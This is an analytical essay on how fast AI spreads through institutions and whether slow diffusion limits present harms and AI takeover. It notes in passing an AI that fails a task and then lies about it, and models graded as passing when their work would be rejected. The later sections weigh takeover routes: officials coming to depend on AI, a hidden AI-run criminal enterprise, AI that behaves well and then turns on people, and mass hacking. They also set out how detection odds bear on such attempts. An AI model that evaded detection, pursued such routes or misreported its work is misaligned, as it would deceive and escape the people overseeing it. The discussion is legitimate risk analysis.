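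Work on the trajectory probably has the most leverage if timelines are 10 years or longer. A slower takeoff and more years of safety research make it likelier that there will be a future to improve. Today's models learn from human writing and may be easier to align than their successors, which would favor survival on short timelines, but Forethought thinks the benefits of more time outweigh this. It could not tell whether people could improve the future more on long timelines or short ones. On long timelines they would understand the problems better, but the people now worried about AI would probably have less influence over whoever was building it, especially if that was a government or a Chinese company. Because this factor is unclear, the group bases its conclusion on the higher chance of survival and tentatively suggests planning for something like 2045.

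This gives people who work on trust or institutions a reason not to abandon slow projects just because AGI might come soon. It is less helpful to someone who wants to protect fraud victims for the victims' own sake, because the calculation only includes effects on the long-term future. Leverage must also be multiplied by probability, so a person who thinks the 2027 scenario is six times as likely as the 2045 one should plan for 2045 only if their work would do more than six times as much good in that scenario.

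Forethought published all this as a rough note for feedback and said it was less confident than usual in both the methods and the conclusions. The calculation treats the future as worthwhile only if it is close to the best possible, and it leaves out any difference between timelines in the last step towards that outcome. The authors think many of their simplifying assumptions are too strong, and Mia describes several of her numbers as "illegible guesses". They had expected long timelines to come out best, but a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to put short timelines first. They consider the two products more important than any of the figures.

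## How quickly AI spreads through economies and institutions

Forethought had to guess how widely AI would have spread by each of its three dates, and the engineer has to make a similar guess about banks. If banks need fifteen years to adopt what AI can already do, fraud and the defences against it will still be changing long after her three-year forecast comes true. If they need only two years, much of what she could build will soon be obsolete.

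The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, and they present this as the median outcome without attaching probabilities to it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In a talk of the same name at a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicted that generative AI would come to mediate most knowledge work, as the internet does now.

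### From a capable model to a changed workplace

The argument follows the stages described earlier, from invention to diffusion, and identifies something that slows each one.

AI models can often do a task, but not reliably enough for people to stop checking the work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. The problem grows with the length of the task. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes. It will finish a 10-step task without error about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Agents that catch some of their own errors do better, but a method that makes one product reliable often doesn't work for another. Buyers can't learn much about reliability from exam results. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on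 the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering bar exam questions.

Organisations adopt AI much more slowly where mistakes can kill people or send them to prison. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old patient records, such a prescription was almost a sure sign of sepsis, but a warning is only useful before the doctor suspects sepsis, when there is no prescription yet.

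Kapoor and Narayanan had also compiled about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child mistreatment. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Kapoor and Narayanan think the main reason is that testers struggle to anticipate how more complex models will fail. They expect this caution about complex models, which regulators often enforce, to continue.

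Even where safety matters less, a new tool may bring little benefit until people reorganise their work around it. Factories that switched to electricity gained little efficiency at first. According to the economic historian Paul David, the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. The benefits came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they hired and trained them. Nobody could have worked out these arrangements in advance, so different industries had to experiment.

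AI developers also have to run experiments, some of which are slow. A chess program can improve by playing against itself for a few hours, but a self-driving car has to improve on real roads, where every round of testing puts people at risk. This process took more than two decades. Much of what employees know about their own organisation isn't written down, and privacy rules can stop one hospital's lessons from reaching another. Learning more about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people. Kapoor and Narayanan think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow a rapid increase in such experiments for the sake of AI development.

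Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, so even very fast improvement in models would not necessarily change society quickly. In a 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they extend this argument to AI that improves itself, because a better design doesn't remove obstacles outside the system.

The diffusion argument has two obvious gaps. AI companies can deploy models internally without waiting for anyone else, and so can criminals. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) acknowledges the second gap, noting that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption. The diffusion argument is mainly about jobs and growth, and it offers little reassurance about crimes such as scam calls to parents that imitate their daughter's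 voice.

### Adopters who don't wait for permission

The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that this picture came from looking only at the most cautious users. The group thinks the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads. Two days before the group began writing, the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent sexual fantasies for hours. The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

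A hospital that wants a sepsis tool needs long meetings, a contract worth millions, new IT staff and training for its doctors, but a doctor can ask AI for a second opinion on a phone. Scott Alexander, a physician and blogger who belongs to the AI Futures Project, says that he and a growing number of his colleagues type in treatment plans and ask whether anything looks wrong. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI to help them code, and the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. It expected all of these numbers to rise further.

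The group cares most about three kinds of adopter: AI companies, governments and armed forces. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. *AI 2027* had placed the equivalent event more than a year later. In April 2025, reporters noticed that the Trump administration's new tariffs, which made little economic sense, matched what four popular chatbots recommended when asked how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI but would not say who had done the calculation. If a staff member did ask a chatbot, a few minutes of use affected most of the world's trade.

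This shows that AI can influence important decisions without any institution agreeing to its use. Aggressive adopters set the pace for everyone else only if they can outcompete them. A software company that uses agents well can undercut its rivals, who then have to copy it or shrink. But a doctor with a chatbot can't change how the hospital books operations, and an insurer can't automate refusals if the law requires a person to make them. In those cases, adoption moves only as fast as the slowest person who has to agree to it. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories, but expects superhuman AI to help overcome them, partly by getting bureaucracies to cut red tape.

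The group also disputes the lesson from self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades spent developing self-driving cars reflect how many examples AI needed at the time, which could change. This is a good argument for driving and much office work, but it applies less to medicines, because even a system that learns a great deal from each patient has to wait ten years to see whether a drug causes cancer in that time.

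### Slow uptake as a sign of missing capabilities

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks people who blame slow diffusion are mostly making excuses for the models. Earlier in 2025, he argued on his podcast's website that big American companies were holding back because it was hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for his show, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and this had lengthened his timelines.

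By December, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, was calling the slow-diffusion argument "cope". He thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the reply missed what makes human workers valuable, which is that they can learn each new task from a few words of feedback. Another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and next week the biologist will have another small task that nobody has trained a model for. It wouldn't be worthwhile to build a separate training process for every such task.

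He argues that an AI that could learn like this would spread extremely fast. Following the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he notes that skilled immigrants join an economy straight away. An AI worker would be easier to take on than any immigrant, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself instead of hiring someone untested. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would willingly spend trillions on AI that could replace them.

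The comparison with immigrants works best for jobs that need no licence. A surgeon who moves to another country often has to requalify, however good she is. An AI surgeon would face the same rules, and it is unsettled who would be liable for its mistakes. Human-level AI would remove most of the cost of training and integration, but it would not by itself change the law. Employers who stood to save trillions would lobby to change it.

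Patel thinks uptake is slow because human-level AI hasn't arrived, while proponents of the normal-technology view think it is slow because the world absorbs AI slowly and will continue to do so. On Patel's account, slow uptake today reveals little about what will happen once human-level AI arrives. He expects that within a decade or two, with AI perhaps five to ten years from learning on the job as well as people do and improving gradually until then. Someone can therefore accept the evidence that people make little use of AI today and still expect a sudden change later.

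### What the usage figures count

The two camps have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same surveys. AI as Normal Technology calls the debate "surreal". Much of the disagreement comes from comparing numbers that measure different things.

| What people counted | Result | Date | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who used generative AI | 40% | August 2024 | How often they used it |
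| Share of US work hours in which people used it | 0.5–3.5% | August 2024 | Whether the hours went better |
| Legal professionals who used AI | 79%, up from 19% | 2024 | Which tasks they used it for |
| Doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis | 12%, up from 11% | 2024 | Whether the answer changed the treatment |
| Government employees who used AI daily or several times a week | 51% | 2025 | Whether their offices worked differently |
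| ChatGPT users who chose a "thinking" model on a given day | Under 1% | 2025 | All use of simpler models |

The first two rows come from the same study. If the 40% were also the share of workers who used AI at work, the average user spent between half an hour and three and a half hours of a 40-hour week with it. The researchers estimated that labour productivity rose by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is exactly a quarter of the share of work hours spent using AI (0.5% to 3.5%). This suggests that they assumed AI makes an hour of work about 25% more productive and multiplied that by the share of hours, rather than measuring extra output.

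AI use can be widespread but light, because adoption surveys count a person once whether they use AI for a minute or all day. If every adult in the country had used AI as much as the average user did in 2024, its share of work hours would still have been only 1.25 to 8.75%. Any further growth would have to come from people using it for longer and for more tasks. These figures are over two years old and predate agents that can work on their own for hours, so the share today is probably much higher.

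The surveys of doctors are harder to reconcile. The 76% that the AI Futures Project cites and the 12% in the table both describe roughly 2024, so growth can't explain the difference. The surveys must have asked different questions or reached different doctors. The 12% comes from the American Medical Association, which also found that a majority of doctors used AI in some way, including to transcribe dictated notes. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is sensible for doctors to ask even an unreliable AI for a second opinion, since they can ignore a bad suggestion and a good one may help them catch a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think such figures show that doctors are about to hand over their decisions.

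Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far sooner than Netflix or Instagram. Two months is long enough for curious people to try a free website, but not for anyone to reorganise their work. A year later, ChatGPT's user count had apparently only doubled to 200 million. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast. People had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper and connections improved. Now new AI features reach everyone on the day of their release, and people have to keep deciding whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion slightly faster but made it feel dramatically faster.

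Their own most striking figure, in the last row, also shows how quickly a barrier to adoption can disappear. Hardly anyone used the thinking models when they had to pick them from a menu. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to them automatically. Some of the delay that looks like slow human habit is due to poor product design, which a company can fix quickly.

The hours people spend using a technology are an imperfect guide to its importance. The AI Futures Project points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon has changed retail a great deal. Effects on that scale should eventually appear in employment and output.

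Large economic effects from AI have so far been hard to find. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that AI could soon destroy a large number of white-collar jobs. A year later, according to a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the journalist Derek Thompson found that the US economy had average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. He concluded that AI was still affecting the economy as a normal general-purpose technology would.

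National averages can hide concentrated losses. Copywriters and translators had already lost a substantial amount of work by early 2025, and a country can lose many of its translators without a visible change in unemployment. But some confidently predicted losses never happened. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan knows of no specific skill in which radiologists still beat AI, but he suspects that a job is more than a bundle of tasks.

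Radiologists still have jobs even though AI seems able to read scans, which is a problem for Patel's view. He could answer that a program that reads scans is very different from one that can learn the rest of a radiologist's work.

### Agents at work and agents in tests

Agents should deepen AI use, because they can take over whole tasks rather than just answer questions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners who build agents, conducted between July and October 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot. Among the deployed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the results.

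About half of the systems served the organisation's own employees. Teams said in interviews that they released agents internally first because mistakes did less damage there and colleagues could monitor the agents. One agent prepared the paperwork clinicians use to ask insurers to approve a treatment. Developers didn't always welcome better models, because an agent's instructions and tests tend to fit the quirks of one model and an upgrade can break it. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

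Pan and colleagues recruited partly through events at Berkeley and their own professional networks, and they studied systems that were already in use. Their sample leaves out organisations that tried agents and gave up, which probably makes the results look too favourable. On the other hand, the best models in the study are now several generations old, so current systems may do better. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of what is typical.

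The results fit both explanations of slow uptake. Developers named reliability as their biggest problem, as Patel would expect. They also gave up some capability to keep control, which is how Kapoor and Narayanan expect careful organisations to behave. The two explanations are connected, because developers would not need to stop an agent after ten steps if they could trust it to continue.

Capability has since risen very quickly, at least on one demanding test. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures the share on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the test, reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and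 about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

That is a sixteenfold increase in thirteen months. The index measures what a model can do, which belongs to the first stage of the path from invention to diffusion, so the 41% is not the share of freelance work that AI now does. Someone had already defined each project and gathered the files, and evaluators checked every result. No client had to find the agent, trust it, or decide who was responsible if the work infringed a copyright. To measure diffusion, one would look at freelancers' earnings, or at how many contracts clients now give to agents instead.

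Still, a higher score can change which choice is sensible. Suppose a client pays a freelancer $1,000 for a project. An agent would cost $50 and checking its work another $200, and if the work isn't good enough, the client hires the freelancer after all.

| Chance that the agent's work is good enough | Expected cost of trying the agent first |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1,225 |
| 21% | $1,040 |
| 41.3% | $837 |

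With these invented prices, the agent becomes worth trying once it succeeds more than 25% of the time. A sensible client would have ignored agents through most of their improvement and then switched to them for every project. This favours Patel's view that uptake can jump when capability does. But if checking cost $500 rather than $200, the client would still be better off hiring the freelancer when the agent succeeds 41.3% of the time. The cost of checking falls as people learn where agents usually fail, and as insurers and courts settle who pays for failures, which is the slow process that Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

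### What would separate the views

In their joint November 2025 essay in Asterisk, the two camps also explained why AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI, but not if strong AGI came into use within the next decade. Until strong AGI, people whose task is automated can usually move to another one, and whatever AI still can't do limits the speed of the whole process. When AI automates part of AI research, for example, the rest of the research becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up without exploding. Strong AGI would also be better than people at the tasks they moved to. The members of the AI Futures Project added that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it spends years being as good as top humans at most jobs but not all of them.

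The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* raises the same problem. When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to brain work, but it's unclear what they would turn to if machines took that over too. Kapoor and Narayanan expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it. That would require people to remain useful as supervisors, or at least to insist on keeping the role.

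Most of the evidence people quote doesn't favour either camp, because the two agree about so much of the near future. Both thought AI might well match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Both also expected most people to still have jobs in early 2029, so Thompson's figures for 2026 don't favour the normal-technology side. Neither camp would be very surprised if an AI in 2029 sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris and then lied about it.

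In the joint essay in Asterisk, both sides wrote that AI short of strong AGI would not be able to operate on its own for long periods. That expectation already looks wrong. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the announcement because Google had not released the code and the supposed "single prompt" was thousands of lines long. But they accepted that it added to growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task with little or no help. This evidence removes one reason to expect diffusion to stay slow, though it doesn't refute their account of diffusion, which was never about what models can do.

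They have also named some results that would count against their view. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra suggested testing whether AI becomes reliable when given enough computing power to triple-check everything. Narayanan said that a positive result would be "super convincing", though at the time he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would be enough. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the two authors concede that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI achieves recursive self-improvement by building better versions of itself. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A forecasting contest could test the first prediction within a few years.

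None of these results would directly show how fast institutions change. Finding that out requires observing ordinary organisations after a jump in capability like the one on the Remote Labor Index. If the normal-technology view is right, freelance platforms might change within a year or two, while hospitals and courts would take far longer, however good the models became.

An AI that could learn on the job would be the clearest test of why adoption has been slow. Suppose a model could learn one laboratory's slides in an afternoon, as a new technician does. If most laboratories still weren't using it five years later, the obstacles would have been organisational. If they adopted it within months, and banks and insurers soon followed, Patel would have been right that companies had held off only because earlier AI wasn't worth hiring.

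## Whether slow diffusion limits both present harms and takeover

If banks, hospitals and courts do take decades to absorb what AI can already do, both of the engineer's friends could use this in their arguments, but each would be applying slow diffusion only to the harm that worries the other. The friend who wants her to fight fraud could say that takeover is a distant worry, because AI can't seize power through institutions that hardly use it. The friend who wants her to turn the job down could say that AI won't do society much damage in the few years before superhuman AI arrives.

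### One brake on two kinds of harm

Someone who applied it consistently would argue as follows:

1. AI does harm only when somebody deploys it.
2. Present harms grow as people use AI more, and for more important things.
3. AI could take over only after people had built it into the systems that confer power, such as armies, governments, banks and factories.
4. Institutions adopt AI slowly.
5. So slow diffusion will limit both present harms and the risk of takeover for years to come.

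Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to the view that slow diffusion limits both present harms and takeover, since they think AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it. Anyone who thinks slow adoption limits one kind of harm needs a reason to think it doesn't limit the other. For example, someone who dismisses mass unemployment because companies adopt AI slowly, but expects a takeover in 2029, has to explain how AI will gain control of a country whose companies barely use it. Predicting that AI will have hollowed out the courts by 2029, while dismissing takeover because adoption is slow, requires a similar explanation of how the courts will come to use AI by then.

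The answer also depends on what "limit" means. Suppose present harm is proportional to the share of institutions using AI, that share grows at a steady pace, and takeover becomes possible once it reaches half. One unit of harm is the damage AI would do in a year if every institution used it.

| Years until every institution uses AI | Harm in the first 5 years | Years until takeover becomes possible | Total harm before then |
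|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 20 | 5 |

With these invented numbers, slower diffusion cuts the harm of the first five years by three quarters but quadruples the harm suffered before takeover becomes possible. A society with twenty years to adapt might learn to prevent much of that harm, which would reduce the total. Still, if takeover has to wait for diffusion, slow diffusion is a poor reason to ignore present harms. The friend's argument that fraud hardly matters works only if takeover, or at least takeoff, comes as soon as expected even when everyone else adopts AI slowly.

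### Who has to start using the AI

Somebody has to run an AI system before it can hurt anyone, but that somebody needn't be a bank or a ministry.

| Who must adopt AI | Harm | Real example | Does slow institutional adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institution | Wrong decisions about benefits | The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to pick childcare-benefit claims for investigation, and wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. | Yes |
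| An institution | Mass layoffs | In 2023 the Indian e-commerce company Dukaan replaced about 90% of its support staff with a chatbot. | Yes, though small firms can move fast |
| An individual | Emotional dependence | In 2023 users of the companion chatbot Replika described grief after its maker changed how it behaved towards them. | Hardly |
| An individual | Cheating | British universities confirmed almost 7,000 cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24. | No, and it delays the response |
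| An attacker | Fraud | In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. | No, and it delays the defence |
| An attacker | Hacking | In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. | No, and it delays the defence |
| Only an AI company | An intelligence explosion | AI writes over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, though no explosion has followed so far. | Only if AI needs practice in the outside world |

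Slow diffusion clearly delays the harms in the two institutional rows. A start-up founder can replace a support team within weeks, but a large bank must first deal with unions, regulators and old software. This delay protects people only from new systems. The Dutch case, which Amnesty International documented in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), began years before ChatGPT, so slow uptake of today's models would not have protected those parents.

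Individuals can start using chatbots without an institution's approval. A student can start the evening before an essay is due, while the university may take years to redesign its exams. *The Guardian*'s 2025 figures for Britain could include only the cheating cases that universities had proved. Most of the present harms that people worry about from chatbots, as opposed to AI in offices, spread through this kind of individual use.

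Slow diffusion therefore delays some near-term harms but not others. It is less clear whether it would delay takeover, because people disagree about whether takeover is more like the case of the tax authority or that of the AI company.

### Takeoff inside an AI company

The AI Futures Project places the takeover risk with the AI company. In its scenario, everyone except AI companies, governments and armed forces can be slow to adopt AI. The group notes that some government archives still haven't switched to computers, but it considers this less important than the fact that the politician at the top won office by being good at Twitter.

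The AI companies come first in this sequence. Regulators hardly touch their internal work, their staff know how to use AI, and they can run the newest model as soon as it works. If that model speeds up research, the next one arrives sooner and speeds up research more. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI development already relies heavily on AI, so they expect automation to increase gradually rather than cause a sudden explosion. The AI Futures Project replies that nothing in its own forecast is sudden either, and that change can be gradual at each step but still dangerously fast overall.

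Even so, an AI that became superhuman inside a data centre would need a way to gain power outside it. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, the philosopher Gus Skorburg (2026) considers four routes. Officials might come to depend on AI so heavily that it could steer them. An AI might run a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught. AI systems might behave well for a long time and then turn on people once robots could do without human supply chains. Or an AI might break into every computer on Earth at once.

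These routes need very different amounts of diffusion. Governments have to adopt AI before officials can depend on it, and someone has to build and buy a great many robots before AI can manage without people. Slow diffusion would hold back both. But an AI that makes its money from crime or breaks into computers doesn't have to wait for people to adopt it, so it belongs in the attacker's row of the table.

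Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that a company could reach superintelligence in private. He argues that people and models become good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks a model has nothing to practise on. The internet contains a great deal of working code, so a model can learn programming from real examples. But it offers mostly descriptions and advice about negotiating with an armed group, or judging which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

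He considers two ways around the problem. A model might learn far more from each example, but that doesn't help if there are no examples. It might practise in simulations, but automated researchers couldn't tell whether a simulation was accurate if they didn't yet understand the task. Some of the information doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows what real customers will pay for until they choose.

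Automated researchers cut off from the world could only improve their scores on tests. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and Reed thinks this is already happening in programming. On SWE-bench, a popular programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the AI's changes that automatic graders accept. An AI company's scores could therefore rise sharply while its models learned little that works outside the tests.

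If Reed is right, a company has to put AI to work in hospitals, armies and factories before it can build an AI that could outwit the people who run them. Slow diffusion would then delay takeoff. Present harms would also come first, because the AI would learn from the same deployments that put people out of work or mislead them. This is probably the best argument that slow diffusion limits both present harms and takeover.

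This argument has a large gap, though. Reed himself makes an exception for programming, and much of hacking is like programming because the AI can try an attack on a copy of the software and immediately see whether it worked. An AI might therefore become superhuman at breaking into computers while remaining a mediocre negotiator. AI companies aren't really cut off from real-world feedback, either. In 2025 the AI Futures Project pointed out that ChatGPT had a few hundred million conversations a day, and asked how good a model would have to be at learning from examples to get something useful from them. Many of those conversations end before anyone finds out whether the advice worked, so they may teach a model less than one would expect from their number.

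A superhuman learner could also leave the data centre knowing little about business or politics and learn both very quickly. Reed doubts that anyone could perfect such a learner without testing it on varied real problems. He admits he wants his conclusion to be true and tells readers to discount it accordingly. His suggestion that policymakers worry too much about internal deployment probably deserves the most discounting, because relaxing the rules on it would be dangerous if he is wrong.

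### What the AI companies report

Companies' own results offer some evidence of how far research automation has gone. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% of the total in April to 91% in September, yet around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

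AI could do much of the coding without speeding up research by much, because the rest of the work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to run, would still take as long. Suppose programming takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes it five times as fast. Programming now takes 6% of the original time and everything else still takes 70%, so the project finishes only 1.3 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the project would finish only 1.4 times as fast.

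In a *Financial Times* interview on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement, calling it a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, AI now helps researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find errors, but Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process runs by itself.

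The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since AI could help with every stage without making the whole process much faster, and four releases may be four versions of similar technology. But they explain the same success differently. In October the company credited Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in the organisation, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for AI's share of the gains. Google has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in a newspaper, so the main reason to give the October finding more weight is that it answers a definite question.

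METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, points the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent the pace from rising again. He thinks a simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

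Other tests show how much people still contribute. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI results in which agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks to do with running trained models. OpenAI said that humans were still central. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, by the research group Epoch AI, of whether models could invent a training technique as useful as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Their best attempts achieved 15% of its improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

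These tests may soon give less warning than people would like. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on are also becoming harder to measure.

The jump from 44% to 91% in five months is the most important figure for the diffusion argument. Hospitals don't change how they work that fast, so the obstacles that slow down institutions seem to be much weaker inside an AI company. But Google reported no significant acceleration even after that jump, so Kapoor and Narayanan can fairly say that heavy use doesn't guarantee a large effect, even among the most enthusiastic users.

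### Attackers who adopt before defenders

Slow diffusion tends to delay defenders more than attackers, because attackers usually have less to organise. A fraudster who wants to clone a daughter's voice needs a recording and a cheap program, and can move on if the call fails. A bank that wants to detect the fake voice needs a contract, a legal opinion and a way to deal with honest customers whose voices sound artificial over a bad line.

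Software security is one example of this gap. Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, much the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to around 1,400.

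Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), Infosecurity Magazine covered VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Maintainers may have made some fixes that the ledger doesn't yet show. A private report doesn't tell attackers where to look, but anyone with a similarly capable model might find the same flaw independently.

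After the maintainers release a fix, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a known flaw into a working attack, and a hospital takes 60 days to install the fix. The hospital is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the hospital changes nothing, it is exposed for 58 days. If the hospital also uses AI and installs the fix in 10 days, it is exposed for 8 days. Of these three cases, the hospital is worst off when only the attackers use AI and best off when both do.

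Large software companies may be closer to the last case. Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any earlier full year and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). Volunteers who maintain a small but widely used program don't have a large company's staff.

The same gap would help an AI that tried to take control by breaking into computers, because it could exploit the same unrepaired software that criminals do. Slow adoption by defenders can therefore make both present harm and takeover more likely, the opposite of the five-step argument's prediction. Slow adoption also makes the engineer's job more valuable, if she can get banks to adopt their defences sooner.

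### AI that is capable but unreliable

Skorburg agrees that AI's limits reduce the danger of takeover but thinks they make slower harm more likely. He starts with Waymo, which spent more than a decade making its self-driving taxis dependable inside small areas with wide roads and good weather, and extended the areas as the cars improved. By June 2026 the taxis had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people had on the same roads. Companies released AI agents, by contrast, with a huge range of abilities before anyone could depend on them.

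Test scores can hide the difference. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time. If it gets four tries and any success counts, it fails only when all four tries fail. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, so its success rate is 99.8%. If it has to succeed all four times, the rate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. The gap narrows as the model gets better:

| Success on one try | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
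|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 6% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 81% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 96% |

The calculation assumes that each try is independent. A model that always solved four fifths of its tasks and always failed the rest would score 80% on all three measures, and its owner would soon learn which tasks not to give it. Real agents can be much less predictable. On a test of tax work that Skorburg cites, the best models got 78% of single attempts right but got five in a row right only 29% of the time. Five independent attempts would give the same 29%, which suggests that the mistakes were scattered almost at random, and an accountant using such a model would have to check everything.

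Skorburg points out that every route to takeover requires AI to be reliable for a long time in messy social situations, where it has improved much more slowly than in mathematics and coding. An AI that runs a secret criminal business and avoids detection on 99% of days has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. If it avoids detection on 99.9% of days, its chance rises to 69%. Similar arithmetic applies to an AI that has to manipulate officials without ever arousing suspicion.

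But which column of the table matters depends on the consequences of failure. A scammer can call a thousand parents and needs only one to pay. A hacker can keep trying to break into the same system. Both can profit from AI that usually fails, whereas a bank defending against them has to stop nearly every attempt. A takeover attempt would also need to be highly reliable if people would shut the system down after the first failure. If failed attempts went unnoticed, or many copies could try separately, a low success rate could be enough. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Skorburg's reassurance therefore depends on people noticing early failures and acting on them.

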